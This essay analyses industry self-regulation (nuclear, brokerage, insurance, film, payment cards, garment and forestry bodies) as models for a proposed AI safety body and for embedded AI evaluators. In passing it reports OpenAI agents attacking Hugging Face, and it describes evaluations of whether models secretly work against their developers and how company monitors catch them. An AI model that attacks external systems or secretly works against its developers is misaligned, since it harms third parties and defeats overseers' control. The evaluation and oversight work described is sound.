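In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and around half the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. INPO survived, and all the operators stayed in it. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that output from these reactors rose by about 10%, mainly because they spent less time out of service. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not appear to decline as output rose, and that it improved on some measures.

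So an industry body can survive the arrival of competition. But INPO was almost twenty years old by then, and competition between power plants is unusual. Well-run and badly run reactors produce the same electricity, so operators don't win customers by having more advanced reactors. An operator makes money by keeping its plant running, and an unplanned shutdown immediately reduces its income. The data also cover minor faults much better than disasters, which are too rare to provide useful statistics.

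An AI company that waits for an inspector may lose customers to a rival with a newer model. It also has secrets that a utility doesn't. If Google's engineers joined an inspection of Anthropic, as engineers from one utility join INPO's inspections of another, they could learn how Anthropic trains its models. An AI body would therefore need inspectors who don't work for a rival. INPO's peer inspections probably depend more on the lack of competition between utilities than its grades do.

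### The brokers' regulator

Stockbrokers have always competed for customers. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate the stock market, but thousands of small dealers traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations to regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the following year.

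At first, membership of NASD was legally voluntary, but the act allowed the association to forbid its members from giving outsiders a dealer's discount. A member could buy securities from another member at a trade price and resell them at a profit, while a non-member had to pay the same price as the public. Dealers who relied on that business could hardly afford to stay out, so NASD did not need to persuade them that regulation was good for the industry in the long run.

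Some firms stayed out of NASD anyway, and for years the SEC regulated them directly. In 1983 Congress required nearly every broker that dealt with the public to join. NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA, which now has more than 3,000 member firms.

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when Congress passed the Maloney Act, wanted industry bodies to do most of the regulating while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes. It also inspects FINRA, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers.

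### Fines and expulsions

A new brokerage has to show FINRA that it has enough capital, qualified managers and a workable plan for supervising its staff. Most of its brokers must pass exams. FINRA's own employees then inspect the firm, more often if they consider it risky, and use software to screen for suspicious trading patterns. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record online, but FINRA publishes no overall grade.

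Many cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case, and the firm can appeal to a higher FINRA council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

FINRA regularly uses its heaviest penalties. It expelled 16 firms and barred nearly 400 people in 2018, and expelled two firms and barred about 250 people in 2020. Its largest financial penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. It fined Robinhood's brokerages another $26 million in 2025.

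Fines of this size wouldn't deter a frontier developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in revenue equal to Robinhood's record penalty about every nine hours. An AI body would need to impose much larger fines or rely on expulsion.

Expulsion from FINRA is severe because a broker can't legally deal with the public without being a member. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the case. The court thought that letting a private body put a company out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional. A purely voluntary body would avoid that problem, but only because a company it expelled could keep doing business.

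FINRA gets most of its money from member fees, which depend on things like a firm's revenue and number of brokers. Members can't withhold the fees without losing the right to do business, and no single firm pays most of the total. FINRA's by-laws also require more board members from outside the industry than from inside it.

### How the brokers' regulator failed

Those safeguards came partly from a scandal. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that NASD owned, hardly ever quoted prices for many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that NASD had failed to police the dealers and had given them too much influence over how it was run. NASD moved regulation into a separate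 subsidiary and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

NASD could also be slow. Stratton Oakmont, the brokerage later made famous by *The Wolf of Wall Street*, cheated small investors from around 1989. NASD took action against it several times but didn't expel it until December 1996.

Bernard Madoff, a onetime chairman of Nasdaq, ran the largest known investment fraud while his brokerage belonged to NASD and then FINRA. He committed the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate. The SEC missed more chances to notice it than FINRA did, but FINRA's own 2009 review found that its examiners had missed some too.

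Punishment often fails to keep bad brokers out of the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers' records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About half of those caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again, and some firms seem to specialise in hiring them.

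FINRA still misses serious wrongdoing, even with legal force and a government supervisor. But brokers can't escape it by leaving, which may be its most important feature for a competitive industry.

### What is known about SAFA

SAFA began as an idea from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for the United States to create a body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation and compared the body with FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Straits Times reports that he expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to hire excellent researchers and pay for a lot of computing.

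Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI has confirmed the project on the record and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. But SAFA's name, timetable and functions, and the candidates to run it, all come from unnamed sources in the outlet's later report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

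A detailed Chinese summary of that report by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions:

- Supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release.
- Setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Working out what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have already made.
- Accrediting independent auditors.

The third function could be very useful. For example, several companies have promised to withhold a model until its safeguards are adequate, but each decides for itself what "adequate" means. If SAFA defined the word, an auditor could determine whether a company had broken its promise.

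The organisers hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some people in the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up. They would like SAFA to add tests of its own. Nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the threshold at which a model needs evaluation. Meta, whose chief executive opposes such shared standards, would probably be outside the first round, as would many developers of open-weight models. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, but it is unclear how SAFA could make an unwilling company comply. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He says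 he objects to who writes the rules, not to having them.

Stan notes that the reports don't say how SAFA would punish anyone. The omission is striking because SAFA is modelled on FINRA, and without penalties it might end up closer to the early Responsible Care programme.

The organisers have considered people for its top jobs including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. But 李 adds that nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list, and that some may no longer be under consideration.

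The field is so small that two possible scientific advisers to SAFA could have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and might apply to SAFA for accreditation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject extremely well, but SAFA would need firm rules to keep either of them from judging their own organisation.

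In early December 2026, SAFA still appeared to be a plan without a published charter or a confirmed chief executive, though the companies' target date had not yet passed. Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work in August, but he remains chair of Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He could become an energetic supporter of SAFA, but with less control over what Google does.

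### Inspectors inside the company

While SAFA is being developed, companies have begun to let in some outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators. These are independent researchers who work inside an AI company for a time and can see things it doesn't normally show outsiders, such as unreleased models and records of their training. Until recently, most outside evaluators had only a short time to test a nearly finished model, and they did so from their own offices.

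Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would give third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". This was the one part of his plan for slowing AI development that Anthropic adopted without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. An evaluator with such access could presumably follow up a suspicion by searching files and asking the staff who would know.

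It is unclear how far Anthropic has carried out its promise. It had already worked with METR, whose *Featured Research* page lists a March 2026 test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and a May review of part of Anthropic's risk report. These were separate projects, whereas Amodei promised something permanent.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations:

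| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | METR chooses its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with a longer visit planned for early 2027 |
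| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Six people would put in 24 person-months over four months if they all worked full time, compared with about nine for an INPO team of twenty that stays two weeks. The main difference is what each team may look at.

INPO's inspectors check whether a company runs its plant properly, while OpenAI's four assessors mostly study models and tests. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find that a model behaved well in every experiment without learning whether managers had overruled a safety team to release it.

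The assessors also have much less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report might well keep quiet.

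OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and in many cases it approves the members of the assessment teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access similar to an employee's to a company's code and computing systems. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the proposal.

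OpenAI has some reasonable arguments. Its Slack messages contain trade secrets and private conversations, and an evaluator may work for a rival next year. The company says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that no law forced OpenAI to sign the agreements, although the company has linked them to its promises under the White House Accord.

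The agreements are still hard to reconcile with Altman's promise in September, since employees don't usually leave after six weeks or need permission to talk to a colleague. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. His firing means he isn't a neutral witness, but he knew the arrangements for outside investigators firsthand because he was OpenAI's technical contact for those investigating its agents' July attack on the software platform Hugging Face.

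### Who may publish, and who pays

Outside evaluators have gained some freedom to publish. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the page, but readers couldn't tell what the report would have contained if approval hadn't been required.

Apollo has negotiated better terms. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, and it has the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement.

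Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It has to find independent evidence, such as a gap in the test records, or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim formally. If Apollo finds no such evidence and OpenAI refuses to confirm, the claim stays out of the report, but Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

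The other assessors have different terms. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters because a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months before customers see it.

INPO also keeps its findings from the public, but shows its grades to the other utilities' chief executives. OpenAI's rivals will see only what the assessors publish. Members of a private agreement among AI companies would need a way to learn whether the others were keeping their promises, which four contracts with a single company don't provide.

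The available accounts don't show who pays the assessors' salaries. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with computing power and tools. METR says on its website that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, effectively free use of their models. It has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Goodfire sells its technology, and thezvi thinks its work looks much like ordinary contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

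Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. If METR published a harsh report, OpenAI could invite someone else the next time. FINRA examiners don't face this risk, because brokers can't choose their examiners or refuse to let them in. SAFA could give evaluators some of the same security by accrediting them and assigning them to companies, but the companies would have to give up the right to choose their own.

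### SAFA compared with INPO and FINRA

| Part | INPO | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Voluntary, but the industry's insurer requires it | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided; Meta and many open-weight developers probably outside at first |
| Written rules | Standards above the legal minimum | Detailed rulebook, with SEC approval for most changes | Planned standards for testing, incident reports and existing promises |
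| Inspection | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | FINRA staff and computer monitoring of trades | Support for outside testers; own testing undecided |
| Grading | 1 to 5, shown to chief executives | No published grade, but public disciplinary records | Not reported |
| Penalty | Embarrassment, higher premiums and the risk of NRC action | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not reported |
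| Appeal | Discussion of findings with INPO | FINRA council, then the SEC and the courts | Not reported |
| Funding | Members' dues | Mainly compulsory fees | Mostly industry money in Hassabis's proposal |
| Regulator behind it | NRC | SEC | None at launch |

SAFA could copy many of these features without a government. Its members could sign contracts that let inspectors in, set fines in proportion to revenue and send disputes to an independent arbitrator. They could pay several years' fees in advance, so that a company that disliked a report couldn't cut off the money. They could also give outsiders most of the board seats, as FINRA does. A court could then enforce some of the rules even though joining was voluntary.

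The small number of companies makes expulsion harder to use. FINRA can expel a broker and still have more than 3,000 members. If SAFA expelled OpenAI, its standards would no longer cover one of the three leading developers that founded it, and it would lose a third of its income if the three shared the costs equally. The other two might also have to compete against a company with fewer restrictions, so they would be tempted to overlook a breach. OpenAI would know this and might not believe the threat of expulsion.

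Threats of smaller penalties are more credible. INPO made effective use of a single grade shown on a screen, and SAFA could grade each developer on how quickly it reports accidents or how well it protects its models from theft. But utility executives mostly had nothing to gain from a colleague's bad grade, whereas an AI company might show a rival's grade to the rival's customers. That would make the penalty stronger, but it would also give every member a reason to lobby for easy grading.

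Membership also needs to bring benefits from the start. NASD's early members got a discount that outsiders couldn't get, and nuclear operators got insurance. SAFA's reported plans include nothing similar. Its approval would be more valuable if large customers refused to buy models without it, or if insurers charged unapproved developers more.

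## Enforcement by insurers, buyers and distributors

An industry body may not need its own penalties if companies its members depend on refuse to deal with rule-breakers. A manufacturer can't last long without insurance or customers, even if it can ignore its trade association for years.

The earlier testing example shows how much dependence this takes. A developer earned 6 by keeping the rule and 10 by breaking it while its rival kept it. Suppose a distributor brings in a share s of the developer's profit, notices a breach with probability q, and then drops the developer. Breaking the rule now earns 10(1 − qs) on average, which is less than 6 only when

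qs > 0.4

So even a distributor that noticed every breach would need to handle more than 40% of the developer's business and be willing to lose those sales itself.

### Underwriters Laboratories

In the early 1890s, fire insurers were covering buildings full of electrical equipment that nobody had tested. They hired an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, which ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The next year, Merrill opened a laboratory in the city with money from insurers and $350 of equipment.

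Underwriters Laboratories published its first list of approved electrical products in 1898 and labelled the products. Its 1901 charter allowed it to sign contracts with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. An insurer could charge more for a building with unapproved wiring, or refuse to cover it. Owners therefore asked electricians for labelled products, and electricians asked shops for them. A lamp maker that refused testing lost sales even though it never dealt with a fire insurer.

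Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tested samples and later sent inspectors to factories to check that the goods still matched the samples. Over time, cities and states required such approval in their building codes, so goods still needed the label even when an insurer didn't ask for it. Codes in nearly every state now require smoke alarms certified to a UL standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement. UL gradually lost its dominant position after 1988, when the US Labor Department began to recognise rival laboratories.

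The UL label could also mislead. Federal Pacific Electric sold circuit breakers with that label for decades, until the company's new owner admitted in 1980 that many didn't fully meet UL's requirements.

### The Hollywood Production Code

In 1930 the trade association of the big American film studios adopted a Production Code that limited how films could show sex, crime and religion. The association's staff reviewed films, but a studio could appeal their decisions to a jury of producers from other studios. The jurors usually sided with the studio, knowing they might need the same favour later, so studios largely ignored the Code.

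Catholic bishops then organised the Legion of Decency, and millions of people pledged to avoid films it condemned. In July 1934 the association abolished the producers' juries and opened a stricter office under Joseph Breen. His staff read scripts before filming and watched the finished films. Members agreed not to distribute or show a film without the office's seal, and a breach carried a $25,000 fine.

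The seal mattered because the five largest studios also owned cinemas. In cities with more than 100,000 people, at least 70% of the cinemas that showed new films first had ties to one of the five. A film without a seal could still play in small independent cinemas, but an expensive one had little chance of recovering its cost there.

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against Paramount and the other studios in a competition case, and over the following years the five studios that owned cinemas had to separate from them. The cinemas' new owners were losing audiences to television and wanted any film that sold tickets. Many showed the Italian film *Bicycle Thieves* although Breen had refused it a seal. United Artists released the comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal in 1953 and made a profit. The association replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

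### Payment cards

In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies combined their security rules into one standard, PCI DSS. It covers, for example, encrypting card numbers and limiting which staff can see them. A shop that accepts cards has a contract with a bank, and the bank has a contract with the card companies. If the shop breaks the rules, a card company can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop. As a last resort, the shop can lose the right to take cards, which would ruin most shops. A shop can't avoid the rules by switching to a less strict card company, because all five use the same standard.

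Large merchants must have an assessment every year, usually by an outside firm, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. Verizon, which sells assessments, found that only 28% of the organisations it examined in 2019 had remained fully compliant between their annual assessments. Heartland, a payment processor, passed an assessment in 2008, the same year thieves stole tens of millions of card numbers from it. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in 2009 but restored it within months.

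The card companies still have this power, but they use it cautiously against large merchants. In 2005, when thieves were already stealing card data from customers of the retailer TJX, Visa agreed to suspend fines on TJX until the end of 2008, provided the retailer kept working towards compliance. Visa would have lost a lot of business by cutting off a chain of that size, as TJX presumably knew.

### The Bangladesh Accord

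On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings for each one, with deadlines for repairs. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from every brand in the Accord, and this happened to over a hundred factories. A union could also take a brand to arbitration for failing to do its part, and a court could enforce the result. Unions brought two such cases in 2016. Both ended in settlements, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million.

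Factories had repaired about 85% of the original hazards by 2018 and more than 90% by 2020, although most missed their deadlines. But the labour researcher Mark Anner found that the prices brands paid factories fell by 13% in the years after the disaster, which left less money for repairs.

The Accord lost its independence in Bangladesh because the factory owners had allies there. A court ordered its local office to close in 2018. After long negotiations, a council that includes factory owners as well as brands and unions took over the inspections in 2020. The brands and unions signed a new binding agreement the following year.

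### Who could refuse an AI developer

AI developers depend on several kinds of company, which differ in how much harm they could do by refusing to deal with a developer.

| Who refuses | What the developer loses | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Cover for lawsuits and accidents | Go uninsured or set money aside |
| Large corporate customer | That customer's revenue | Sell to others |
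| Cloud provider | Computing, and sales through the provider's marketplace | Move to another provider or sell directly |
| Chip supplier | New chips | Keep using its old ones or buy another make |
| App store | Its phone app | Use its website and sell to businesses |
| Investor | New money | Spend the cash it has |

Cloud providers are the best placed on this list to enforce an agreement, because a developer can't run its models without computers and moving to another provider takes time.

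### What insurers do in 2026

Insurers don't sell developers enough cover to have much influence over them. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, while insurers that specialise in AI estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, one of those specialists, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

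Insurers have also prepared to stop covering AI risks for other businesses. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude these risks from corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, but AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) explains that many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies.

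An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check how safely anyone uses it. Policies that don't mention AI are hardly better, because the insurer may never have asked which models its customers use. The broker Aon estimates that such policies cover more than 90% of insured AI risks. Specialist AI policies are more promising, because the insurer often runs simulations to measure how often a model makes mistakes before agreeing to cover it.

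UL's history suggests that insurers could have more influence through the businesses that use AI than through the developers, much as fire insurers influenced manufacturers through the owners of buildings. For example, a hospital's insurer could agree to cover AI errors only if the hospital used approved models. Insurers have a strong reason to care which models their customers use, since one faulty model could affect thousands of customers at once. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not thousands of connected claims.

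But competition between insurers could undermine such a condition. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in the autumn of 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Brokers might also steer clients away from an insurer that demanded approved models. The fire insurers had less trouble with this kind of competition because they sponsored UL together through their national association.

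Insurance might also strengthen the White House Accord. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that if a safety problem had been reported internally under the Accord, the company's insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover its executives' personal liability. Executives would then have more reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

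### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. For example, suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, and a $5 million precaution would halve that chance. The expected saving is $10 million, so a sensible uninsured developer would pay for the precaution. A fully insured developer with a fixed premium would save nothing by taking it. An insurer can restore the incentive by checking for the precaution and cutting the premium by $10 million, or by refusing to cover developers that don't take it.

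Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall when insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers can achieve more where companies would otherwise take too little care. Trout thinks this applies mainly to AI catastrophes, because customers already punish developers for everyday errors. Competition to lead the market also makes companies neglect rare disasters more, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

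In 2025 Trout concluded that a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, might bankrupt several start-ups but not giants such as Google. By late 2026 that danger had become less pressing, since Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Trout already considered competition and overconfidence bigger problems than insolvency.

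Trout finds that some insurers are better than others at preventing accidents. A mutual insurer is owned by its policyholders, so it shares their interest in avoiding losses. A specialist learns the industry, and an insurer without competitors keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. Large potential losses also force an insurer to study the danger in advance instead of waiting for claims. Still, Trout acknowledges that sceptics have a point, because Three Mile Island's operator had liability cover from a specialist insurer before the accident.

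Insurers are also much worse at pricing dangers they haven't thought of. Trout's review suggests that they have coped fairly well with nuclear accidents, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them by surprise. AI may well create dangers they haven't foreseen too.

Trout doubts that developers will buy enough insurance voluntarily, or that insurers will offer it. He thinks a law requiring cover for many small AI risks would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives. He proposes a narrower law that would require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and bar them from using captives. The developers could set up a mutual insurer, as the nuclear operators did. If they refused, the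 government could make insurers form a joint association to provide the cover.

Insurers told Trout that a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year, and he expects hardly any offers above $500 million. If $2 billion of cover also cost 10%, the premium would be $200 million a year. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so a discount for good safety practices would hardly affect when it released a model. An insurer could affect the timing by refusing cover if the law required developers to be insured. Most of the insurer's power would then come from the government, and a private agreement without such a law would lack that power.

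A mutual would share SAFA's problem of having few members. Trout sees an advantage in letting rivals vote on each other's conduct, but they could vote for easy conditions or make entry expensive for newcomers. He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. However, he says it did not fund the research, and his plan favours a mutual over start-ups like his employer.

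### Customers, app stores and investors

Large corporate customers already set some conditions. Trout notes that developers can hardly sell to big companies without general liability and cyber insurance, and buyers commonly ask software suppliers for an outside audit of their data security. These conditions protect the buyer but don't address harm to strangers, such as the victims of a terrorist helped by a model.

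A single customer is rarely large enough to deter a breach by threatening to leave. Anthropic's two largest customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By the formula above, at least four customers that size would have to leave together for the lost revenue to outweigh the gain from a breach. Leaving would be fairly easy, since many of Anthropic's biggest customers have no long-term contract.

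Buyers can also push a developer to drop its own limits. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports, citing Politico, that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its tools be used in certain offensive operations.

App stores have been reluctant to act against a large developer. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores, but both apps stayed.

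Investors have little power over Anthropic for now. The company has raised $141 billion and still has most of it. thezvi concludes that the founders' special shares will let them largely run the company indefinitely. Shareholders who disliked its safety record could sell, but they would struggle to outvote the founders or cut off its funding.

### When the enforcer is also a shareholder and a rival

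Amazon and Google have far more power over Anthropic than its other investors or its customers do. Reuters reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through their cloud services, and they also rent it computers. But both companies own shares in Anthropic and sell competing models.

Even losing 47% of its sales may not be enough to deter Anthropic. If profit falls in proportion to sales, the two companies together would have to notice about 85% of breaches to make cheating unprofitable. If half of the affected customers bought directly from Anthropic instead, it would lose less than a quarter of its sales, and cheating would still be profitable even if the companies noticed every breach. Withdrawing the computers Anthropic uses would hurt it far more, but could also shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on, so Anthropic might doubt that either company would do it.

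Owning shares in a developer makes the cloud providers more lenient toward it. Suppose a provider owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and refusing to sell a new model cut the developer's value by 2%. The provider would lose $2 billion on its shares, nearly six times the total of about $351 million that Anthropic paid the cloud providers in sales fees in 2025. Computing contracts add to the cost of refusing. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, another rival developer (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

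Rivalry could instead make a provider too harsh. A cloud company gives up about 16 cents in fees for every dollar of Anthropic's sales that it blocks. If half of that spending moved to its own model at a 40% profit margin, it would earn 20 cents, more than the fees it lost. It could therefore profit from punishing a developer that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

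Chip suppliers have similar conflicts. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. No cloud or chip company appears to have dropped a frontier developer for breaking a safety promise.

Hollywood's Code worked despite the same conflict of interest. The studios had promised in advance not to show films without a seal in their theaters, and after 1934 Breen's office, rather than a jury of rivals, decided which films got one.

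Cloud providers could similarly agree not to sell any new frontier model that lacked an independent auditor's certificate, and arbitrators could hold them to it, as they could the brands in Bangladesh. Applying the rule only to new models would keep existing customers' services running and make the threat more believable. I think requiring the certificate would mostly solve the problem of biased judgement, as long as neither the cloud providers nor the developers chose the auditor.

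A harder problem is that AI companies don't depend on each other equally. Each big film studio needed its rivals' cinemas because none owned enough to cover the country. Anthropic needs Google's computers, but Google can run and sell its models without Anthropic or Amazon. A rule enforced by cloud providers refusing service would therefore constrain Anthropic much more than Google, so Anthropic would have little reason to accept it. Large customers and their insurers could treat developers more evenly. A bank that bought only certified models could apply the same rule to Google and Anthropic, and unlike Amazon, it would have no model of its own to promote.

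## Outsiders, rival standards and departures

If banks and hospitals bought only certified models, AI developers would find it harder to break an agreement. But other customers could still buy from a developer that never joined, so an agreement can fail even when every member follows its rules. Outsiders may take the business that members turn down, and a rival body may offer a label that is easier to earn. Once one member leaves, the others may also have less reason to stay.

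### Business that moves to outsiders

Suppose the members of an agreement turn down $100 million of risky business and outsiders pick up $60 million of it. Economists call this leakage, and here the leakage rate is 60%. If the outsiders are as careful as the members, the agreement still prevents 40% of the harm. But if they cause twice as much harm per dollar, their $60 million does as much damage as $120 million of the members' business would have done, and the agreement has made things worse. With a leakage rate of ℓ, and outsiders who cause r times as much harm per dollar as members, an agreement reduces harm only if

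ℓr < 1

The members give up $100 million in either case and may not know which case they are in. The outsiders can also spend their new revenue on better products, which makes them stronger competitors the following year.

### Two labels for wood

Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The next year, environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). A forest owner who wants its label hires an accredited auditor, who checks the forest against principles on matters such as workers' rights, indigenous peoples' land and rare habitats. Other audits follow the wood through sawmills and factories, so that a shop can sell a labelled table. Environmental, social and business members each have a third of the votes, so timber companies cannot write the rules alone.

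The American Forest & Paper Association, whose members owned most of the country's industrial timberland, approved its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), in 1994. Participating companies at first reported on themselves, much as chemical companies did under Responsible Care.

Campaigners then put pressure on retailers. After two years of protests, Home Depot announced in August 1999 that it would give preference to certified wood, and its rival Lowe's followed a year later. Timber companies now needed a label that large buyers would accept. SFI had introduced optional outside audits in 1998, and over the next few years it gave outsiders seats on its board and created a product label. It separated from the trade association in 2007.

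FSC made its own label easier to get. Paper mills couldn't buy enough certified pulp, so in 1997 FSC let manufacturers label products that mixed certified wood with other wood. It later required that the other wood not come from the worst sources, such as illegal logging. Greenpeace International let its FSC membership lapse in 2018 because it thought the label no longer protected forests reliably.

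By 2015, SFI covered about 100 million hectares in the United States and Canada, compared with about 70 million for FSC, and the gap has since widened. (Some forests have both certificates.)

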